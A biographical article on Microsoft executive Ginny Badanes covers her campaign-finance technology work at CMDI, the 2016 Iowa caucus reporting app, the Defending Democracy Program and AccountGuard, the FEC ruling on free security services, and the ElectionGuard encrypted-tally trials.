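# Ginny Badanes: her career in political technology and her work at Microsoft

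## Campaign work and first years at Microsoft, 2003 to 2018

Ginny Badanes is the general manager of Tech for Society at Microsoft. She leads a global team that works on election protection, journalism and human rights, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Ginny Badanes*. She has spent her career working on the technology that political campaigns and parties use, first at a supplier to Republican candidates and, since 2014, at Microsoft.

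She graduated from Duke University in 2003 with a major in political science. Before joining Microsoft, she worked at CMDI, a Washington firm that sells fundraising, data and compliance software and services to Republican campaigns and committees. She became vice president of political services there and, according to the German Marshall Fund, advised presidential and Senate campaigns on using data and technology in their finance and treasury operations.

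Her published biographies do not give the year she joined CMDI or name any of the campaigns she served. The Wilson Center's *Ginny Badanes*, a biography from 2016 or later, credits her with over 13 years of work with political campaigns and committees. That would put her start at about 2003, straight out of Duke, though not necessarily at CMDI. In a press release, CMDI (2012) listed clients going back to Ronald Reagan in 1980, including George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, four Republican presidential contenders in 2008 (John McCain, Mitt Romney, Rudy Giuliani and Fred Thompson) and Romney again for 2012. The list shows the sort of campaign that CMDI's staff dealt with, but not which ones she worked on.

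### What a campaign treasury does

In a large US campaign, the finance staff raise the money and the treasury staff deposit it, check that each gift is legal, pay the bills, and keep track of debts. The treasury also reports all of this to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that administers and enforces federal campaign finance law. The two groups' aims conflict because fundraisers have targets to meet, while the treasury has to stop or correct gifts that break a rule. A member of CMDI's political department described this conflict, along with more ordinary treasury mistakes, in Campaigns & Elections' *3 easy steps to avoid the threat of FEC penalties*. If nobody has to approve a bill, for instance, the campaign may pay it twice or not at all, and if nobody records an unpaid bill, the debt will be missing from the next FEC report.

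The rule on excessive contributions illustrates the work. For the 2011–2012 cycle, the FEC (2011) set the limit at $2,500 from one person to one federal candidate per election. A primary, in which a party chooses its candidate, counts separately from the general election, so a donor could give the same candidate $5,000 in total, but no more than $2,500 for each election.

Suppose that a donor sends a Senate campaign a cheque for $4,000 and notes on it that the money is for the primary. The campaign can keep $2,500 for that purpose, and the other $1,500 is over the limit. The FEC's *Redesignating and reattributing contributions* (2010) set out what had to happen next, with every deadline counted from the day the treasurer received the cheque:

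- Within 10 days the campaign has to deposit the cheque or send it back.
- Within 30 days it should have worked out whether the gift is excessive. The FEC encourages this but does not require it.
- Within 60 days it must either hold a signed instruction from the donor that cures the problem or have refunded the $1,500.

Until then the campaign may not spend the $1,500, and it must keep a written note of why the gift might be excessive and include that note in its report. The donor can cure the excess by redesignation or reattribution. In a redesignation, the donor signs the $1,500 over to the general election, where it counts toward a separate $2,500 limit. In a reattribution, which is open to people with a joint bank account, the $1,500 becomes a gift from the other account holder, often a spouse, and counts toward that person's limit. Whichever the campaign asks for, it must tell the donor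 that a refund is also available.

If the donor had not marked the cheque for the primary, the campaign could have moved the $1,500 to the general election without the donor's permission, provided it notified the donor within the 60 days and offered a refund. If the cheque had been for $6,000, from an account with a single holder, the campaign would have had to refund $1,000, because the two limits together allow only $5,000. The FEC's current guide, *Remedying an excessive contribution*, has the same three deadlines and adds that the treasurer is ultimately responsible for meeting them.

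Handling one such cheque is a small clerical job, but a big campaign receives thousands of pieces of mail, thousands of online donations and hundreds of cheques a day, according to the CMDI employee writing in Campaigns & Elections. Many donors give several times, so staff may notice an excess only when they add up the gifts, and they may miss it if the database lists the same person twice under slightly different names. The limit also changes. Roll Call's *FEC Increases Contribution Limits for 2014* (2013) reported that it went from $2,100 in the 2006 cycle to $2,300, $2,400 and then $2,500 in 2012, and that the FEC raised it to $2,600 for 2013–2014.

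CMDI's software was designed for this work. Its main product, Crimson, designed by the firm's founder John Simms, is a donor database with built-in FEC compliance tools, so fundraisers and treasury staff work from the same records. CMDI's *FEC Reporting & Compliance Services* describes what the firm's staff do now. They screen gifts for donors over the limit, write to those donors, track the replies against the deadlines, draw up refund lists and prepare the FEC reports. The firm points out that a campaign can usually keep an excessive amount by reattributing or redesignating it. Much of the service's appeal to campaigns is that it helps them keep this money.

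Other CMDI products served the fundraisers more directly. *The future of the fundraising arms race*, an article Simms wrote with Trevelyan, a Democratic competitor, describes how Romney's 2012 campaign used a CMDI program called ComMITT to track its "bundlers", the volunteers and professionals who collect large gifts from other people. The program recorded each approach to a donor, and the finance team could see how every bundler was doing. In an early 2012 press release, CMDI claimed that its users accounted for 55 percent of all Republican funds raised nationally. The figure is the company's own, but CMDI was plainly a large firm in its market.

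Badanes seems to have worked more with CMDI's clients than on its code. In an interview with TheBridge, a network for people who work in technology and politics, she described her focus there as customer engagement and support, and recalled that as a young employee she nearly cried the first time she was "chewed out" by a client. She said she took with her to Microsoft the skill of arguing for a customer's needs while keeping her own institution's aims in view.

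### The move to Microsoft

She joined Microsoft in 2014 as a strategic adviser on its Technology and Civic Engagement team. For the first four years, her job was to help political organisations use technology, with a preference for Microsoft's own. The Defending Democracy Program, the election-security work for which she later became known, began in April 2018.

Dan'l Lewin, a corporate vice president and a veteran of Apple's early years, ran the team. ITIF's *Dan'l Lewin* lists the team's fields as civic technology, campaign technologies and academic outreach. Its political work was partly meant to sell Microsoft's products and partly to showcase them. Shortly before the 2016 primaries, Microsoft reported that the Republican National Committee was building dashboards on Power BI, the company's data analysis product, and that the Democratic National Committee had a new system, based on Microsoft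 Dynamics, for tracking problems at polling places. That summer, both parties' conventions used Microsoft software and devices. OnMSFT's *New Microsoft video highlights the company's role in the Republican and Democratic National Conventions* identified Badanes as the Republican adviser on Microsoft's campaign technology team. Although the company worked with both parties, her role was tied to one of them, presumably because of her years at CMDI.

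### The 2016 Iowa caucuses

The best documented project of these years is the reporting app for the Iowa caucuses of 1 February 2016. The caucuses are local party meetings, held in almost 1,700 precincts, and were then the first contest for each party's presidential nomination. The parties run them, rather than the state, and each party collects its own results from volunteers on one evening while the national press waits.

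In the 2008 and 2012 Iowa caucuses, volunteers reported results by touch-tone phone, so one wrong key meant a wrong result. The Republicans' trouble in 2012 went beyond keying errors. With votes unaccounted for, the party named Mitt Romney the winner by eight votes, but the certified count put Rick Santorum ahead by 34. According to The Hill's *Microsoft on the hot seat in Iowa*, Microsoft's civic engagement team approached both state parties more than a year before the 2016 caucuses and offered to supply a better reporting system for free. The parties announced the arrangement in June 2015.

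Microsoft and a partner firm, InterKnowlogy, built two apps, because Republicans and Democrats count their caucuses differently. The apps changed how precincts reported results to party headquarters but did not change the voting itself. Precinct chairs logged in with credentials that only approved people had, entered the results and had to check them again before sending them to Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Headquarters staff used another app that flagged anomalies, and they validated each result before releasing it to a public website. The parties trained their own precinct leaders and kept paper records in case of an audit.

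According to the Wilson Center's biography, Badanes "played a key role" and worked closely with the state parties. This is credible, since her job was working with political clients, but the wording is also typical of a professional biography. Lewin spoke for the project in the press. *Microsoft technology powers the 2016 Iowa caucuses* (Freck, 2016), Microsoft's own account, does not describe how the staff divided the work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the design, planning or negotiation with the parties Badanes did.

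Bernie Sanders's campaign objected to the app in the last week of January. Pete D'Alessandro, who ran its Iowa operation, questioned why Microsoft would give the app away, and other aides noted that Microsoft employees had donated hundreds of thousands of dollars to Hillary Clinton over the years. According to Engadget's *Bernie Sanders shuns Microsoft's vote-counting app* (2016), the campaign also asked why the party had not gone to an Iowa company. The campaign built its own reporting system so that it could compare the figures.

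Microsoft replied that it was providing the technology "solely to administer and facilitate a neutral, accurate, efficient reporting system". The Hill's *Sanders campaign suspicious of Microsoft's role in Iowa caucuses* reported that the Iowa Democratic Party said it fully trusted the app and its makers. A Republican state official called the complaint posturing. The Sanders campaign would not elaborate when reporters asked, and it later backed away from D'Alessandro's remark.

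The donations were weak evidence of bias. They came from individual employees, and a campaign that kept its own tally could expose a false total within hours. Clinton's campaign also had a backup, and Darrow (2016) noted in *Sanders Campaign Burns Microsoft in Iowa* that such parallel counts were common. Darrow also reported a better argument, made by people in the technology industry rather than by Sanders. They said work like this should use open-source software because outsiders can examine it but must take a company's private code on trust. Neither Microsoft nor the party addressed that argument in its statement, though the paper records were the real safeguard.

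Results came in fairly fast on caucus night, but not smoothly. According to Freck, both parties had published results from 95 percent of their precincts by shortly after 11 pm, four hours after the caucuses began. *Confusion reigns as Iowa caucus results are delayed* (2020), from the Iowa politics site Bleeding Heartland, gives some independent support for this on the Democratic side. It covers the caucuses four years later, when a different app failed and the party had posted nothing by midnight, and says that in 2016 the vast majority of precincts had been up by 11.

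The problems came in the last 5 percent of results. Roll Call's *In Iowa, Fight Over Democratic Votes Might Linger* (2016) described reports of delays with the app from around the state, and said the Democratic Party had to ask the campaigns for help finding the results of 90 precincts. The delays mattered more than they would have in most years because the race was so close. Clinton finished with 700.59 state delegate equivalents, the unit in which Iowa Democrats report their result, against 696.82 for Sanders, a gap of under 0.3 percent of their combined total. The state chair had declared Clinton the winner at 2:30 in the morning with precincts still missing, and the Sanders campaign began checking the numbers for itself.

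It is hard to tell how far the app was to blame. Groden (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Voting App Experiences Glitches in Iowa* that users complained on Twitter that it was crashing. Microsoft said that the technology had worked "without a hitch" and that heavy traffic had overwhelmed the parties' results websites. The Democratic Party also denied that the app had caused the delays. It said that a majority of its chairs had used the app, which means that some had not, so part of the overnight chase may have had nothing to do with Microsoft. Even so, Microsoft's description seems too generous given the complaints about crashes.

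On the Republican side, Roll Call found a few complaints about delays but no challenge to the count. Some of Donald Trump's supporters, however, accused Microsoft of rigging the result for Marco Rubio, who had come third. Within a week, people had accused the company of favouring both a Democrat and a Republican, on much the same evidence. In *Some Trump Supporters Crying Fraud in Iowa Caucus*, Groden (2016) traced the Rubio theory partly to the Sanders aides' comments about donations.

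### Turning to election protection

Badanes dates her change of direction to late 2016. In *Finding Unique Avenues to Take Democracy Forward*, a CIPE profile from her later years at Microsoft, she recalls being shaken by allegations of foreign interference on the eve of the November election. She says Microsoft offered her the chance soon afterwards to build a team devoted to preserving and promoting democracy. She thought technology companies had an important part to play in protecting democratic institutions, "so I jumped at the opportunity."

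This is her own recollection, given years later while she was leading the work, and it compresses the timing a little, since Microsoft announced the Defending Democracy Program 17 months after the election. But the motive fits her earlier work. Foreign hackers had targeted campaigns and parties, and she had looked after such customers since her time at CMDI.

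## Protecting political campaigns in the Defending Democracy Program

Microsoft launched the Defending Democracy Program on 13 April 2018, seven months before that year's US midterm elections. Tom Burt, the corporate vice president for customer security and trust, announced it in a short blog post, *Announcing the Defending Democracy Program* (2018). He gave it four aims:

- to protect campaigns from hacking;
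- to make online political advertising more transparent, partly by supporting bills such as the Honest Ads Act;
- to look for technology that could protect voting, and to help officials find and fix cyber threats;
- to counter disinformation, together with universities and think tanks.

Burt described the programme as global, but it was to focus first on the 2018 midterms and the 2020 presidential election. Badanes became its director of strategic projects, and her best documented work there was on protecting campaigns. When she described the programme to Congress in November 2019, she listed three goals, which no longer included advertising.

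### Who ran the programme

Badanes told CIPE that Microsoft offered her the chance to build a team, but other sources suggest that the programme was founded or headed by Burt and Jan Neutze, a cybersecurity policy specialist who had joined Microsoft from the United Nations. M3AAWG's *Cybersecurity and the New Normal*, from an industry group that fights online abuse, credits Burt with leading the programme's development. Two months after the launch, Personal Democracy Forum's *Jan Neutze* described Neutze as the head of Microsoft's Cybersecurity & Democracy Team. A later biography from the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation, says he led the Defending Democracy Program. In 2019 he signed Microsoft's posts about its software for campaigns, and he was still writing about the programme's work in March 2021. Nemanja Malisevic led the programme's international work, according to AICGS's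 *Nemanja Malisevic*.

TheBridge gave Badanes's title as "Director of Strategic Projects, Cybersecurity and Democracy", which almost certainly means she was on Neutze's team. CIPE's wording is fair if it means she helped build a small team from early on, but she did not run the team in these years.

It is harder to say which parts of the work were hers, because "strategic projects" could cover nearly anything and no public document credits her with designing a particular service. But Badanes spoke for Microsoft on campaign security at a House subcommittee hearing on election interference in 2019. Burt wrote that AccountGuard, the programme's main service for campaigns, drew on the company's experience with the Iowa caucuses, the party conventions and its Washington team's political customers. Badanes had worked in all three areas, so she probably influenced AccountGuard.

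### Why campaigns are hard to protect

The *Written Testimony of Ginny Badanes* (2019) compares campaigns to "technology startups with enterprise cybersecurity needs". Apart from a handful of presidential campaigns, they have little money for technology and usually even less security expertise. They have to grow and shut down quickly, on unpredictable budgets.

Francis Taylor, a retired Air Force general, sat on the board of US CyberDome, which offered campaigns free security help. He and Badanes both testified at a House Committee on Homeland Security hearing, the record of which was published as *The Road to 2020* (2020). In a written answer included in that record, Taylor said that campaigns exist to win, so they see every dollar spent on security as a dollar taken away from winning. He added that even a careful candidate may hold back on security for fear that an opponent will spend the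 same money trying to win votes.

Campaigns attract nation-state actors, which are hacking groups that work for a government or have its backing. In August 2018, Microsoft used a court order to take over six internet domains created by Strontium, a group widely associated with the Russian government. One domain imitated the address of the International Republican Institute, which promotes democracy abroad. Another imitated the address of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, and others referred to the US Senate. Microsoft had no evidence that the group had used any of the six in a successful attack.

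According to Badanes, attacks on groups close to candidates, such as think tanks, typically come before attacks on the campaigns themselves. She said Microsoft had seen this pattern before the 2016 US election and the 2017 French election. This would explain why AccountGuard covered such groups as well as campaigns.

### How AccountGuard works

AccountGuard opened on 20 August 2018 as a free service. According to Burt's launch post, *Protecting democracy with Microsoft AccountGuard* (2018), it was open to candidates for federal, state and local office, the campaign organisations of sitting members of Congress, party committees, smaller US firms that mainly sell technology to campaigns, and certain nonprofits. Participants had to use Office 365, Microsoft's paid email and office software.

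An organisation applies online, and Microsoft checks that it qualifies. Once accepted, it can invite its staff, volunteers and board members to add their personal Outlook.com or Hotmail accounts, and each owner has to consent. Microsoft included these accounts because hackers target the private email of a campaign's staff as well as its official accounts. Microsoft's analysts can't tell a personal account from any other consumer's until its owner enrols it. After that, they can connect an attack on it with attacks on the owner's colleagues, and they can warn the campaign as well as the owner.

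The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center watches for nation-state attacks on members' accounts. When its analysts confirm an attempted or successful attack, Microsoft notifies the organisation and, if a personal account is involved, the individual. The notice includes advice on what to do next. If the attack succeeded, Microsoft also recommends specific repairs and offers help by email and telephone.

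Badanes gave the subcommittee an example from 2019, when the analysts noticed that Phosphorus, a group operating from Iran, was targeting the personal accounts of current and former officials, journalists and a staff member on a US presidential campaign. She did not say whether the targets belonged to AccountGuard. The analysts checked their findings against other sources. Microsoft then told the targets and suggested checks they could make in their account logs, informed the US government and finally published a description of the attacks.

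Before 2018, Microsoft already warned customers when a nation-state actor it was tracking had targeted their accounts. AccountGuard added the connection between work and personal email, and more help for people who received a warning. Badanes's reason for the extra help was that a warning does little good if the recipient doesn't know what to do with it. The service covers only Microsoft accounts, so it would not cover an attack on a staff member's Gmail.

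### Free services and the ban on corporate contributions

Federal law bans corporations from contributing to candidates for federal office and to party committees. A service that a company provides free, or for less than its usual charge, can count as a contribution. Microsoft was offering AccountGuard to candidates for free, so it sent the FEC a letter asking whether this was legal. The letter was dated 21 August 2018, the day after Microsoft announced that the service was open.

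Microsoft's lawyers argued that the company had business reasons for offering AccountGuard for free. Baran (2018), in *Advisory Opinion Request (Microsoft Corporation)*, wrote that the service would help Microsoft keep and win political customers and gather data about attacks. Microsoft sometimes bought such data from other firms and could use it to improve all its products. Baran also wrote that if hackers broke into political customers' accounts and compromised an election, the harm to Microsoft's reputation could be severe and lasting.

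Because of two earlier FEC rulings, Microsoft's lawyers had to argue that protecting a reputation is different from improving one. In 2012 the FEC had let AT&T charge political committees less than other clients for processing donations made by text message. AT&T had commercial reasons, such as the expected volume of business and the protection of its brand. But in 1996 the FEC had turned down CompuServe, an early online service that wanted to give political committees free accounts and would have gained publicity and goodwill in return.

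The FEC accepted the argument by four votes to none on 6 September and explained its reasoning in *Advisory Opinion 2018-11* (2018), dated 11 September. It found that the service was not a contribution because Microsoft would be acting for commercial and not political reasons, in the ordinary course of its business, and for more than promotion or goodwill. The FEC noted that Microsoft already sold different packages to different kinds of customer and gave free security training. It treated the "election-sensitive" customers, which included nonprofits and vendors as well as candidates, as a single class and stressed that the offer was nonpartisan. It added that AccountGuard would support the ban on foreign participation in US elections.

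The Campaign Legal Center, a group that favours stricter campaign finance rules, had objected to a draft of this opinion, warning in *Comments on Advisory Opinion Request 2018-11, Draft A* (2018) that almost any gift could pass as protection for a brand. A caterer might supply free liquor because a dry party would hurt its name, or a security firm might give candidates free bodyguards. The group also noted that Microsoft charged its non-political customers for comparable help, and that free services let technology companies build relationships with the politicians who regulate them. Roll Call reported in *Campaigns, Parties Can Accept Free Service From Microsoft, FEC Says* (2018) that Microsoft had spent over $13.6 million on lobbying in that election cycle.

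This is a good objection, and the FEC did not fully answer it. The customers it classed as similar have little in common except their closeness to elections, so the grouping partly assumes what the FEC had to show. Before the vote, the commissioners agreed to put more emphasis on foreign interference, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Microsoft OK to Help Candidates Curb Cyber Threats, FEC Says*, but the final text still relies on brand reputation. The better defence of the decision is that it gave neither party an advantage, because both could have the service on equal terms, though this does not address the worry about lobbying.

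Others may rely on the Microsoft advisory opinion only if their plans match Microsoft's in every respect that matters, so companies with different plans had reason to request their own opinions. Badanes told Congress that the Microsoft opinion had "sparked a series of similar requests", and she cited two. In Advisory Opinion 2018-12, the FEC allowed a nonprofit and its corporate partners to give candidates and parties free security help. In Advisory Opinion 2018-15, it let Senator Ron Wyden spend campaign funds on cybersecurity, a less similar request because it did not involve gifts from companies.

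### Microsoft 365 for Campaigns

AccountGuard could alert a campaign to an attack, but the campaign still had to secure its own systems. To help with this, Neutze announced Microsoft 365 for Campaigns in May 2019, and it went on sale in June. It was a version of Microsoft's software for small and medium businesses, sold at the reduced nonprofit price. Badanes called it "essentially, an easy button". With a click or two, staff with no technical training could switch on the main protections, including a second check at sign-in, scanning of emails for malicious links and files, and controls on phones that held campaign data.

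The programme also trained political professionals, whether or not they were Microsoft customers, and by November 2019 it had taught over 1,000 of them in 13 countries. Badanes told the subcommittee that teaching staff basic habits, such as using a password manager and two-factor authentication, improved a campaign's security more than any new tool.

### The testimony of November 2019

Badanes testified on 19 November 2019 before the House Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for cybersecurity. Taylor appeared with her, as did Richard Stengel, a former State Department official, and Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who studies voting machines. Her written statement contained most of the figures that Microsoft had made public about this work:

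| What Microsoft counted | Figure |
|---|---|
| Customers told in one year that nation-state actors had targeted or compromised them | nearly 10,000 |
| Share of those attacks aimed at business customers | about 84% |
| Share aimed at personal email accounts | about 16% |
| Notifications to AccountGuard members since the launch | over 900 |
| Countries where AccountGuard was available | 26 |
| Share of the attacks on AccountGuard members that targeted US organisations | 95% |

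The total of nearly 10,000 covers Microsoft customers of every kind, most of whom had nothing to do with elections. BetaNews' *Microsoft warns thousands that they are victims of state-sponsored hacking* reported that Burt had already given the same number four months earlier, in July.

The AccountGuard figures are more relevant. They show that government hackers regularly targeted political organisations, and that Microsoft could see enough of this activity to send hundreds of warnings. But a warning may mean either a failed attempt or a successful break-in, and the testimony did not include separate figures for each. It also did not include the number of members or what they did after a warning. Without those facts, nobody outside the company can work out how many break-ins the service prevented, or whether its members were safer than campaigns that never joined.

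TechNadu's *Microsoft Sent Notices of Attack to 10000 of Their Enterprise Customers* put the count at 781 in July 2019, or about 70 a month since the launch. Even if "over 900" meant 999 by November, the rate since July had dropped to about 55 a month. This trend is also hard to interpret, because there may have been fewer attacks or Microsoft may have been missing more of them.

Badanes took the 95 percent figure to mean that democracy groups in the United States should be particularly concerned. She may be right, but the figure is weak evidence. AccountGuard opened first in the United States, then expanded to Britain in October 2018 and to 12 more European countries in February 2019. If most of its members were American, most of the targets would be too.

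She asked Congress for steady federal funding for state and local election officials, so that they could plan ahead and replace old equipment. She also asked for leadership on international norms against state hacking, and cited the Paris Call, a 2018 declaration that 74 governments had endorsed by then. Taylor went further in his written answers and proposed minimum security standards for federal campaigns. When the subcommittee's chairman asked Badanes the same question in writing, she recommended training, a good example from the candidate, and help from companies and nonprofits, but no new rules.

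She listed deepfakes, which are fabricated media made with AI, among emerging threats. She also mentioned a deepfake detection contest that Microsoft had helped launch with Facebook and the Partnership on AI, an industry consortium.

### AccountGuard since 2019

Microsoft opened the service to health care and human rights organisations in April 2020. That June, it added state and local election officials and members of Congress and their staff, according to StateScoop's *Microsoft expands security offerings to election officials*. In March 2021, Microsoft gave the service's members in 31 democracies stronger protection against hackers who try to sign in as someone else. The service reached Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa in November 2024, according to Microsoft's *Expanding AccountGuard to counter growing cyber threats in Africa* (2024).

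AccountGuard is still free and accepting applications, now as part of Badanes's Tech for Society group. Microsoft's *What is AccountGuard?* lists 40 countries, though one of the entries is the European Parliament. The page lists national and statewide campaigns as eligible, but not local campaigns, which the service covered at its launch. Citing local regulations, Microsoft does not offer it to state campaigns in Colorado, Delaware, Illinois, Oklahoma, Wisconsin or Wyoming, or to state elections departments in California. The FEC's opinion did not resolve those restrictions because it addressed only federal law.

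In 2018 Microsoft promised campaigns "state-of-the-art cybersecurity protection". It now tells applicants that AccountGuard is mainly guidance, that it "may provide notification" of an attack, and that it will not make them "hack-proof".

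## Leading Democracy Forward: the team, voting software and local news

Microsoft first used the name Democracy Forward in February 2021, for a donation initiative rather than its election team. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, the company had paused donations from its political action committee, a fund through which employees and shareholders give to candidates. *Microsoft pivots on its Political Action Committee donations after recent online controversy* (Anderson, 2021) reports Microsoft's announcement on 5 February that the committee would give nothing in the 2022 election cycle to members of Congress who had objected to certifying the presidential result. Staff who preferred not to fund politicians could donate to a new "Democracy Forward Initiative", which Microsoft created to support groups working on public transparency, campaign finance reform and voting rights.

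The election team took over the name within about a year. In June 2021, Microsoft's *An update on our effort to help preserve and protect journalism* (2021) still referred to the "Defending Democracy team". By March 2022, the American Constitution Society's *Amy Larsen* (2022), a biography of the team's chief of staff, called it Democracy Forward.

Microsoft does not seem to have explained the change publicly, but the team's work had expanded beyond what the old name described. Larsen's biography lists cybersecurity, disinformation, election integrity, local journalism and corporate civic engagement, which includes helping employees and customers register to vote. The last two were not among the four aims of 2018. The journalism work began in October 2020 as a separate company initiative that drew on the Defending Democracy team's work against disinformation, and by March 2022 it was part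 of the team's job.

Badanes took charge sometime after March 2021, when Jan Neutze was still writing about the programme's work. She was leading the team by 2023, and a speaker page for the 2022 Copenhagen Democracy Summit suggests she was already doing so that year.

### Her titles and her place in the company

Badanes first led Democracy Forward as a senior director, the title used in her biographies for the German Marshall Fund's *Brussels Forum Session* and a 2023 OECD event.

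Badanes was probably promoted from senior director to general manager between August 2023 and April 2024. Cooper (2023), in *Microsoft, Council of State Governments Partner for Election Security Initiative*, reported on her 28 July post within days and called her a senior director. The Aspen Ideas Festival called her general manager by 30 April 2024. Microsoft's author page labels her posts "General Manager" from January 2023 onward, including the 28 July post, but the company appears to update such labels later. The Copenhagen page also has the later title, probably for the same reason.

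Badanes's team belonged to a group run by Teresa Hutson, a lawyer who had joined Microsoft in 2008 and had previously overseen its employment law work. ITU's *Teresa Hutson* gives her title as corporate vice president for Technology for Fundamental Rights, and an Aspen Digital biography of Badanes places Democracy Forward in that group. Hutson's title later changed to corporate vice president for Technology and Corporate Responsibility.

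Hutson and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, both signed the company's November 2023 election commitments. These documents place Badanes's team under Hutson, but they do not show whether Badanes reported directly to Hutson or how closely Badanes worked with Smith.

### How ElectionGuard adds up votes that nobody can read

ElectionGuard is free, open-source software that lets voters and outsiders check that votes were counted correctly. Microsoft began the project in 2018 and announced it in 2019. Josh Benaloh, a Microsoft cryptographer who had published on the subject since 1985, guided the design. Badanes helped run the project and spoke for it. GZERO Media reported that, after the first trial, Microsoft's website published an interview with the Defending Democracy Program's "director of strategic projects", the post Badanes held at the time. Democracy Forward later oversaw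 the software's development.

Publishing every ballot would let anyone repeat the count, but it could also expose how people voted. ElectionGuard addresses this risk by publishing the ballots in encrypted form. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues describe the method in *ElectionGuard* (2024). It works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. For example, 2¹ × 2⁰ × 2¹ = 2².

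Suppose that Ana and Carla vote for a candidate called Lee and Ben does not. With very small numbers, the count would go like this:

1. Before the election, two trusted local people, called guardians, each choose a secret number. One chooses 1 and the other 2. They publish 2¹ = 2 and 2² = 4, which multiply to give a public key of 8.
2. The voting machine records a vote for Lee as 2 (that is, 2¹) and no vote for Lee as 1 (2⁰). For each ballot it also picks a random number, *r*. It multiplies the vote by a mask, 8ʳ, and publishes the result with a clue, 2ʳ. It keeps *r* and the mask secret.
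3. After the polls close, anyone can multiply the masked votes together, and then the clues.
4. The guardians apply their secrets to the combined clue, 64. One gets 64¹ = 64 and the other 64² = 4,096. These multiply to 262,144, which is the combined mask.
5. Dividing the combined masked votes by that number leaves 4. Since 4 is 2², Lee has two votes.

| Voter | Random number | Vote as recorded | Mask (secret) | Clue (public) | Masked vote (public) |
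|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 64 | 4 | 128 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Carla | 3 | 2 | 512 | 8 | 1,024 |
| All three multiplied | | 4 | 262,144 | 64 | 1,048,576 |

The guardians learn the total without removing the mask from anyone's ballot. With numbers this small, an outsider could easily work out the masks. The real software keeps only the remainders after dividing by a prime number more than 1,200 digits long, so nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from a clue. If enough guardians conspired, they could still open a single ballot, so secrecy depends partly on choosing trustworthy guardians.

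An outsider also has to know that the recorded votes and the announced total are valid. A faulty machine might record 50 votes for Lee on one ballot, or the guardians might announce a false total. ElectionGuard therefore publishes zero-knowledge proofs, calculations that confirm a statement without revealing the secret behind it. They can show that each hidden vote is within the permitted limit and that the guardians decrypted the total correctly. Anyone can write a program, called a verifier, to check the proofs and repeat the multiplication.

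Voters can run two checks themselves. Each gets a confirmation code, calculated from the encrypted ballot, and can look it up afterwards to see that the ballot is in the published record. A voter who doubts that the machine encrypted the right choices can challenge the ballot instead of casting it. Officials then decrypt the challenged ballot and leave it out of the count, and the voter fills in a new one. The machine has to encrypt the ballot and produce the code before the voter indicates whether to cast or challenge it, so it can't limit correct encryption to the ballots that voters challenge.

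The method suits elections in which the candidate with the most votes wins, but it does not easily handle ranked-choice voting, where candidates are eliminated in rounds and simple addition is not enough.

### The trials in Wisconsin and Idaho

ElectionGuard was first used in a public election on 18 February 2020, in a primary in Fulton, a Wisconsin town of about 3,000 people. The nonprofit VotingWorks built it into a system that marked and printed ballots. The paper ballots decided the official result, and ElectionGuard produced a separate tally, according to GZERO Media's *Another step in testing ElectionGuard*.

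The software worked, but its designers also hoped it would make voters trust the result. Benaloh acknowledged in Built In's *How Homomorphic Encryption Could Bolster Confidence in Elections* that most voters did not want to hear about the mathematics and that adding electronics might create suspicion.

In June 2021 Microsoft announced a partnership with Hart InterCivic, the third-largest US supplier of voting systems. The first ballot the engineers put through Hart's scanner during development took more than four minutes to process, and they had to cut that to less than a second before voters could use it.

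Franklin County, Idaho, offered the combined system to voters in one district of the town of Preston on 8 November 2022. Two guardians, one of them a former county clerk, set up the keys. According to the ElectionGuard project's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*, 111 people chose the new scanner, and the rest put their ballots in the usual box. The project's figures for participation range from 40 percent to almost 50 percent.

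The county counted the ElectionGuard ballots by hand for the official result. The hand count, Hart's tally and ElectionGuard's tally all matched. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, also confirmed the record with a verifier it had written independently, though it was one of Microsoft's partners in the trial.

The evidence on trust is much weaker. The project's report to the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), the federal agency that certifies voting systems, uses over 100 exit interviews to claim that the trial "significantly improved" voters' confidence. But the interviewers' list of questions covered how voting had gone and what people thought ElectionGuard was for, not whether their confidence had changed. The answers were friendly, and 73 percent of the ElectionGuard users interviewed said they planned to use their confirmation code, though this doesn't show how many did.

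A follow-up survey did ask about confidence, but only seven people replied, five of whom reported a significant increase. The Center for Civic Design, which ran the research, took the low response as a sign of acceptance. It assumed that voters had already said what they wanted to in the interviews, and noted that people who answer surveys often have strong opinions, good or bad. That may be true, but the lack of replies from a small town is not good evidence that the technology increases trust.

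Hart was more cautious in its part of the report. It called the trial a clear success but wanted tests in larger places, in other states and with postal votes. It also warned that the system could not yet handle every common type of voting and needed better protection against equipment failure and human error.

### The handover and its use since 2023

In a Microsoft post of 28 July 2023, Badanes announced that the company would stop being ElectionGuard's main custodian. The Council of State Governments, a nonpartisan association of state officials, would take over ElectionGuard as the first project of a new Election Technology Initiative, run with its partner, The Turnout. Microsoft would continue to provide money and technical help. Badanes wrote that the trials had proven that "the technology works, the theory holds up". The claim about the technology was fair for small elections, but the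 claim about the theory was premature because, by her own account, the theory included the question of whether the process would increase voters' trust.

The handover made sense because election officials have reason to be wary of vote-counting software controlled by one technology company. People had already argued about this in 2016, over Microsoft's app for the Iowa caucuses.

The next trial, in College Park, Maryland, in November 2023, used five guardians, any three of whom could produce the tally. The developers had to freeze the software before finishing the new version. ElectionGuard (2023) disclosed that outsiders could not verify whether ballots kept to the vote limits, and that parts of the check on confirmation codes were missing. The project warned against using that release in any other election.

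MITRE's verifier also reported an error when it first ran, because it and the voting software calculated one value differently. The voting software was frozen, so the team changed the verifier, and the record then passed the available checks. The project was open about this, and the explanation is plausible. Still, changing the verifier so that the election record passes sets an awkward precedent for a system meant to work without people having to trust its makers.

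It also weakens an argument in the Idaho report. Microsoft had urged the EAC to treat a successful real election as a basis for approval, because a sound algorithm can still fail in an actual machine. Hart's four-minute ballot supports that reasoning. But College Park showed that an election can go ahead with important checks missing, so a successful trial should only supplement a technical review.

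By June 2024, ElectionGuard had been used in public elections in five states (Wisconsin, California, Idaho, Utah and Maryland), according to Benaloh and colleagues. In California, it helped audit a count. Democrats in the US House of Representatives had used it to choose some of their leaders, and the Paris suburb of Neuilly-sur-Seine had used it for local votes. It was not used in the 2024 presidential election. Benaloh explained in Dark Reading's *Open Source Tool Allows Voters to Verify Election Results* that officials dislike introducing anything new before a major election.

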